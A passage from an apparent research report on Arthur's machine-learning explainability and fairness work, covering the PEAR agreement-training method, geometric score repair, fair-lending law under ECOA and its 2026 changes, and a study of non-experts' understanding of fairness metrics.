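Avi Schwarzschild, one of the 2022 fellows, worked on this problem at Arthur. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, proposed training the model so that its explanations agree. Their method, PEAR, adds a second goal to the usual one of predicting accurately:

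loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × score correlation]

Both correlations compare attributions from the gradient method with those from integrated gradients. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two methods order the features by importance, and score correlation compares the scores themselves. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations.

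In the preprint, the formula has a plus sign in front of the agreement term. Training minimises the loss, so a plus sign would lower agreement instead of raising it. Take two models with the same prediction error of 0.4, and let λ be 0.5. In the first model both correlations are 0.9, and in the second both are 0.2. With the plus sign, their losses are 0.65 and 0.30, so the model whose explanations disagree has the lower loss. With a minus sign, the losses are −0.25 and 0.10, and the model whose explanations agree has the lower loss. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the code.

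On the California Housing data, PEAR raised agreement between the two methods it trained on from 87% to 96%. Agreement here is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. PEAR also raised agreement between methods that weren't used in training. For example, agreement rose from 56% to 79% between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs, so agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad was barely better than chance before PEAR.

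The cost in accuracy varied:

| Data set | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained with PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

The PEAR column uses λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75. On California Housing, PEAR's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. That loss is about half of the ordinary network's 3.3-point advantage over a linear model, which anyone can explain without LIME or SHAP. With score correlation alone (μ = 0), accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

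PEAR makes networks more like linear models, so any method that did the same might work equally well. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights in a network. It also made the models more linear but hardly improved agreement, so PEAR must be doing something more specific.

To check whether the explanations had become uninformative, they also doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then measured how often an attribution method ranked at least one of these among the five most important. With PEAR, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. The researchers concluded that PEAR does not corrupt explanations. This is generally fair, since random guessing would give about 98%, but they should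 have paid more attention to the SHAP result.

An explanation that ignores random features can still rank income above debt when debt mattered more. Nobody has a correct list of feature importances for a neural network to compare with, and two methods can agree because they share a flaw. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest using agreement as a "sanity check", but training for agreement weakens the check, because a data scientist learns less from agreement the model was trained to produce than from agreement about an ordinary model.

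The team did not test PEAR on people, and said it was still unknown whether it would help practitioners judge models better. Many practitioners could also use XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, which already showed high agreement between explanations on many tables of data without special training.

### What Arthur's customers could use

Arthur gave customers two explanation methods that other researchers had developed, LIME and SHAP. Arthur's *Explainability*, a page of documentation for its older platform, lists the open-source versions of both. LIME worked on tables, text and images, and SHAP only on tables. Neither was available for models that generate text. Arthur's setup guide lists "lime" and "shap" as the only accepted values for the explanation method, with LIME as the default. The customer supplied a program that let Arthur run the model, and LIME then tested 2,000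 altered copies of each case unless the customer chose another number.

The platform's closest equivalent to recourse was a "What If" tool, which let a user change any feature of a case and see the new prediction. The user had to guess which change to try, a step that FastAR automates.

There is no evidence that FastAR or PEAR ever shipped. Arthur's page on the algorithms in its product covers anomaly detection, bias mitigation and a tool for finding where a model performs badly, but neither of these methods. Verma, Hines and Dickerson presented FastAR under its earlier name, FastCFE, in a company blog post, *Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanations*. They called the method an exciting development for "real-world and high-volume use cases" but did not say that customers could use it. Arthur may have tried either method privately with a customer, which public documents would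 not show.

PEAR would have been an awkward fit for Arthur because it changes how a model is trained, and Arthur monitored models that its customers had already trained. A customer could have trained a model with PEAR without Arthur's help, and LIME and SHAP would then have agreed more often on the platform. FastAR suited Arthur better because it needs only black-box access to a model. But someone would have had to write causal rules and set action costs for each customer, then train a new policy whenever the model changed. That work may be why FastAR stayed a research project.

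A note in the 2020 review assigns the resulting intellectual property to Arthur. This establishes who owned the rights to that work, but it is not evidence of a patent or a product. Neither the blog post on FastAR nor the product documentation mentions a patent.

The choice of LIME and SHAP made commercial sense. Arthur promised on its product page *Bring High-Performing AI Into Production Safely & Responsibly* that explanations of individual outputs would help customers with compliance. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and a ranking of features is closer to those reasons than a counterfactual is. But disagreement between the two methods could do harm here. If LIME ranked debt first and SHAP ranked income first, the reason an applicant received could depend on which method the software was set to use.

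Arthur still advertised "explainability" when it released its open-source engine, but its later release notes list no new explanation method. This is true of Nader's *May 2026 Release Notes* (2026), the monthly notes before it back to July 2025, and the August 2026 notes. Arthur had not abandoned lending models, since in February 2026 it added a generator of synthetic credit applications for testing. Release notes record only changes, so LIME and SHAP may still be available to customers who ask for them.

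## Measuring and correcting unfair decisions

A bank can explain every refusal and still refuse one group of applicants far more often than another. Whether that is unfair depends partly on which applicants are compared. Arthur's fairness researchers tried to adjust a model's scores so that two groups would have similar outcomes at any threshold a client chose.

### Why the threshold matters

A hypothetical lender has three applicants in group A and three in group B. Its model scores the A applicants 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the B applicants 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts one applicant from A and two from B. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, but the lender's rates are one third for A and two thirds for B, a gap of one third.

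Now suppose that the A applicant with 0.6 and the B applicants with 0.6 and 0.8 would repay a loan, and that the other three would default. The lender has made no mistakes. Its true positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay that it accepts, is 100% in both groups. Its false positive rate, the share of those who would default that it accepts, is 0% in both. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender meets both standards but fails demographic parity.

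If the lender raises its threshold to 0.7, it accepts only the group B applicant who scored 0.8. The true positive rate is then 0% for A and 50% for B, so the lender no longer meets equal opportunity, although no score has changed.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, proposed averaging the gap over every threshold t from 0 to 1:

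average gap = mean over all t of |rate for A at t − rate for B at t|

The rate can be the acceptance rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate. When the average gap is zero, the model has distributional parity, in the paper's terms. In the example, the acceptance rates differ by 1/3 at every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, so the average gap is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

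Comparing the groups by rank also gives a difference of 0.2 for the lowest, middle and highest scorers alike. This difference is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that would turn one group's scores into the other's. One way to close the gap is to move the two sets of scores toward each other.

### Repairing the scores

Michael Feldman and colleagues introduced this technique, geometric repair, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), where they applied it to a model's input data. Kwegyir-Aggrey and his co-authors, who worked at Arthur and three universities, applied it to a model's output scores. Their paper, first titled *Achieving Downstream Fairness with Geometric Repair*, counts as a joint paper in this report. Adjusting the scores is a form of post-processing, so a client does not have to retrain the model.

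Each applicant first gets a target score, which depends on their rank within their own group:

target = (A's share of applicants) × (A's score at that rank) + (B's share) × (B's score at that rank)

With equal groups, the targets are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If A made up three-quarters of the applicants, they would be 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, and B's scores would have to move three times as far as A's. The repair parameter, λ, then sets how far each score moves toward its target:

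repaired score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × target

| | No repair (λ = 0) | Half repair (λ = 0.5) | Full repair (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Group B | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Acceptance gap at 0.4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance gap at 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average acceptance gap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The paper assumes continuous scores without ties, so groups of three are a simplification, but the arithmetic works the same way.

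Full repair removes the gap in acceptance rates at every threshold, and no other method that does so changes the scores less on average. A partial repair reduces the average gap by the fraction λ, again with the least possible change. However, the theorem treats closeness to the original scores as accuracy, so a repaired score can count as accurate and still be a poor prediction if the original was poor.

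The table also shows a weakness of partial repair. Half repair halves the average gap, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would see no improvement. Paula Gordaliza and colleagues had raised a similar objection about repairing input data in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018). They showed that partial repair may not reduce total variation, a measure of the largest difference between two distributions. Their alternative, random repair, gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. Applied to the scores in the example with λ = 0.5, it would halve the expected gap at every threshold. But two people in the same group with the same score could then get different decisions by chance, which a lender might find hard to defend.

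Even full repair has drawbacks. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender originally accepted one A applicant and two B applicants. After full repair, it accepts one from each group, achieving parity by refusing a B applicant who would have repaid. At 0.5, it accepts two from each group, including an A applicant who will default. The false positive rate is now 50% for A and 0% for B, so full repair has created demographic parity but broken equalized odds.

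For this reason, the method doesn't always use full repair. When a client wants equal error rates, the algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to find the value of λ with the smallest average gap. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the average gap is a convex function of λ. This means any local minimum is also the global minimum, so a simple search will find the best setting.

Even the best value of λ may leave decisions unfair. In the six-person example, the average gap in true positive rates is 0.1 at every value of λ from 0 to 1, so repair does not reduce it. The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting equal opportunity and equalized odds at all thresholds as a consequence of the proof. The proof guarantees only the best result that this kind of repair can produce, and experiments are needed to show how good that result is.

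### Results on income data

The experiments used two data sets to test models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The team compared racial groups in one data set, using logistic regression, and men and women in the other, using a support vector machine. They repeated each test ten times and measured the gaps at 100 random thresholds.

The table below gives average results. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. The team chose λ to equalize true positive rates for the first three columns of numbers and to meet equalized odds for the last.

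| Data and method | Average true positive gap | Worst true positive gap | AUC | Average equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: original model | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.834 | 0.142 |
| Race: geometric repair | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.816 | 0.021 |
| Race: full demographic parity | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.800 | 0.049 |
| Race: Feldman's input repair | 0.042 | 0.106 | 0.810 | 0.103 |
| Sex: original model | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.884 | 0.035 |
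| Sex: geometric repair | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.882 | 0.032 |
| Sex: full demographic parity | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.878 | 0.047 |
| Sex: Feldman's input repair | 0.014 | 0.080 | 0.769 | 0.026 |

On the race data, geometric repair reduced the average true positive gap by almost 90% and lowered AUC slightly. The best λ was about 0.73. Full demographic parity did nearly as well on average, but its worst gap was almost twice as large, so choosing λ carefully was worthwhile. On the sex data, repair also reduced the true positive gap, with almost no loss of AUC.

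The equalized-odds results are less convincing. On the sex data, the gap fell only from 0.035 to 0.032, well within the variation between trials, and the worst gap rose slightly. Full demographic parity widened the average gap, much as it did for the invented lender.

The paper's measure of equalized odds is also flawed because it adds each group's false negative rate (the share of true high earners whom the model misses) to its false positive rate, then compares the totals. A group with a higher rate of one error and a lower rate of the other can have the same total as other groups, although equalized odds requires each rate to match separately. This probably explains why the original model's equalized-odds gap on the race data, 0.142, is smaller than its gap in true positive rates alone.

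Neither data set contains loans, and the published method handles only two groups at a time. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024), by other researchers, adapts geometric repair to entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing.

### What American lending law allows

Many of the company's potential customers were lenders, who cannot freely choose a definition of fairness. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) compared the definitions with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, religion and several other traits.

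When they wrote, federal courts had long accepted two kinds of claim under the act. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that harms one group more than another. To claim disparate impact, a plaintiff had to identify such a policy. The lender could answer that the policy met a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff could then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the lender had refused to use. Nobody had yet successfully used disparate impact to challenge credit scores.

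Employment cases often compare raw success rates, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The invented lender accepts A applicants at half the rate of B applicants, so its ratio is 50%, well below that mark. But in lending cases, higher courts generally expected a comparison of qualified applicants. Kumar and colleagues therefore considered equal opportunity a close match for the law, and on that measure the lender has no gap at 0.5.

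They were more doubtful about calibration, which roughly requires a given score to mean the same chance of repayment in every group. A calibrated model can still give one group far fewer loans, and disparate impact concerns who gets the loans. They also rejected the idea that a lender can be fair just by deleting race and its obvious stand-ins from the data. They cited Gillis, who found that mortgage variables taken together predicted race better than zip code did.

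Equal opportunity is hard to measure. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an error rate calculated from its past loans can be misleading. Federal rules also generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex, except for mortgages. Lenders may ask applicants to volunteer this information to test their own compliance, but few lenders do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer credit, has sometimes had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

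Correcting the scores is legally harder than measuring them. ECOA forbids a lender to use an applicant's protected traits in a credit decision, so Kumar and colleagues thought methods that need those traits at decision time were "unlikely to gain traction". Geometric repair is one such method. Under full repair, an original score of 0.4 becomes 0.5 for someone in A and 0.3 for someone in B. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender would accept the first person and refuse the second purely because of their group. Hines and Dickerson helped write both papers, and the legal analysis in one largely rules out using the repair method in the other for American loans.

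Kumar and colleagues thought it more promising to use protected traits earlier, for instance to correct biased training data, though the law on this was unclear and anything resembling a quota would attract scrutiny. A lender could also test several models or thresholds for fairness and choose the least discriminatory one, without giving the model itself any information about race or sex.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to eliminate its use as far as possible. That November, the CFPB (2025) proposed removing it from the regulation that implements ECOA. After receiving about 64,500 comments, the agency adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. It argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that ECOA, unlike some other civil-rights laws, has no wording about a policy's effects, and that the old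 rule relied on congressional reports instead of the statute. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

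The new rule also blocks an alternative that Kumar and colleagues had recommended. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, through which lenders can direct credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. According to the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs.

The courts may still reverse the changes. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

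Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rules, which mortgage lenders are trying to overturn, according to *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026).

For an ordinary car loan, though, a lender now has less legal reason to correct a gap between groups. Disparate treatment is still illegal, and that is the main legal obstacle to score repair.

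### Whether people understand the choices

Someone has to choose a definition of fairness before software can apply it. Dickerson's lab at the University of Maryland tested whether people without technical training could understand the options. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two online surveys of American adults. All but one of the paper's authors were at Maryland.

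In the first survey, 147 people read a description of demographic parity as a rule that a manager must follow, then answered an average of 6.2 out of nine questions about it correctly. In the second, 349 people each read one of four rules for hiring: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The average score was 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding reliably. Most of the original questions were true/false or yes/no, so someone guessing might have scored a little under 50%.

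People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Participants scored 11 points lower on the rule about false negatives than on demographic parity. The false negative rule requires an employer to reject qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. The comparison is shaky because only four of the nine questions about false negatives passed the reliability check. The lower score is plausible, though, since several participants couldn't see why an employer would reject qualified people at all.

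People who understood a rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it. In the second survey, participants' confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their score.

These results should worry anyone designing a dashboard that lets users choose between fairness metrics. Data scientists and compliance officers would probably do better than the public, but a user who feels sure of a choice may still have misunderstood it. Simpler wording might help. Rejecting qualified men and women at equal rates is mathematically the same as accepting them at equal rates, and the second wording is easier to grasp, although the survey did not test it. A dashboard could also show how many people in each group would gain or lose a loan under each option before the user picks one.

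The lab also studied whether face-detection software works equally well for everyone. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) added realistic noise to photos and found that products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google generally made more errors on people who were older, darker-skinned or masculine-presenting, and on dimly lit photos. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to academic models. Neither paper lists Arthur as an affiliation.

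### Bias correction in Arthur's product

Arthur's documentation for its older platform describes one method of correcting bias, the Threshold Mitigator. It doesn't change the scores but gives each group its own threshold, following an approach that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published in 2016. For the six applicants, thresholds of 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B would accept two people from each group. The customer chooses which definition of fairness the thresholds should satisfy. Many of Saha's participants struggled to understand this kind of choice.

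The Threshold Mitigator is simpler than geometric repair, but a lender that wants to accept more or fewer people has to calculate a new pair of thresholds. Both methods also have the same legal problem, because the lender must know each applicant's group and hold the groups to different standards. The Threshold Mitigator would suit uses where the law allows this, or an internal test of what the lender would give up to achieve parity.

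Arthur also released code for downstream fairness, so developers could try the research without buying the platform, but the release is not evidence that any customer used it. In 2022 Wenchel talked about adjusting a model's outputs to meet customers' fairness constraints. That description fits the Threshold Mitigator and geometric repair equally well, so it does not show that the fellows' method had reached the product.

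Arthur probably no longer offers bias correction to new customers. Its 2026 web pages mention bias mitigation only in general terms, if at all. Customers on the older platform may still have the Threshold Mitigator.
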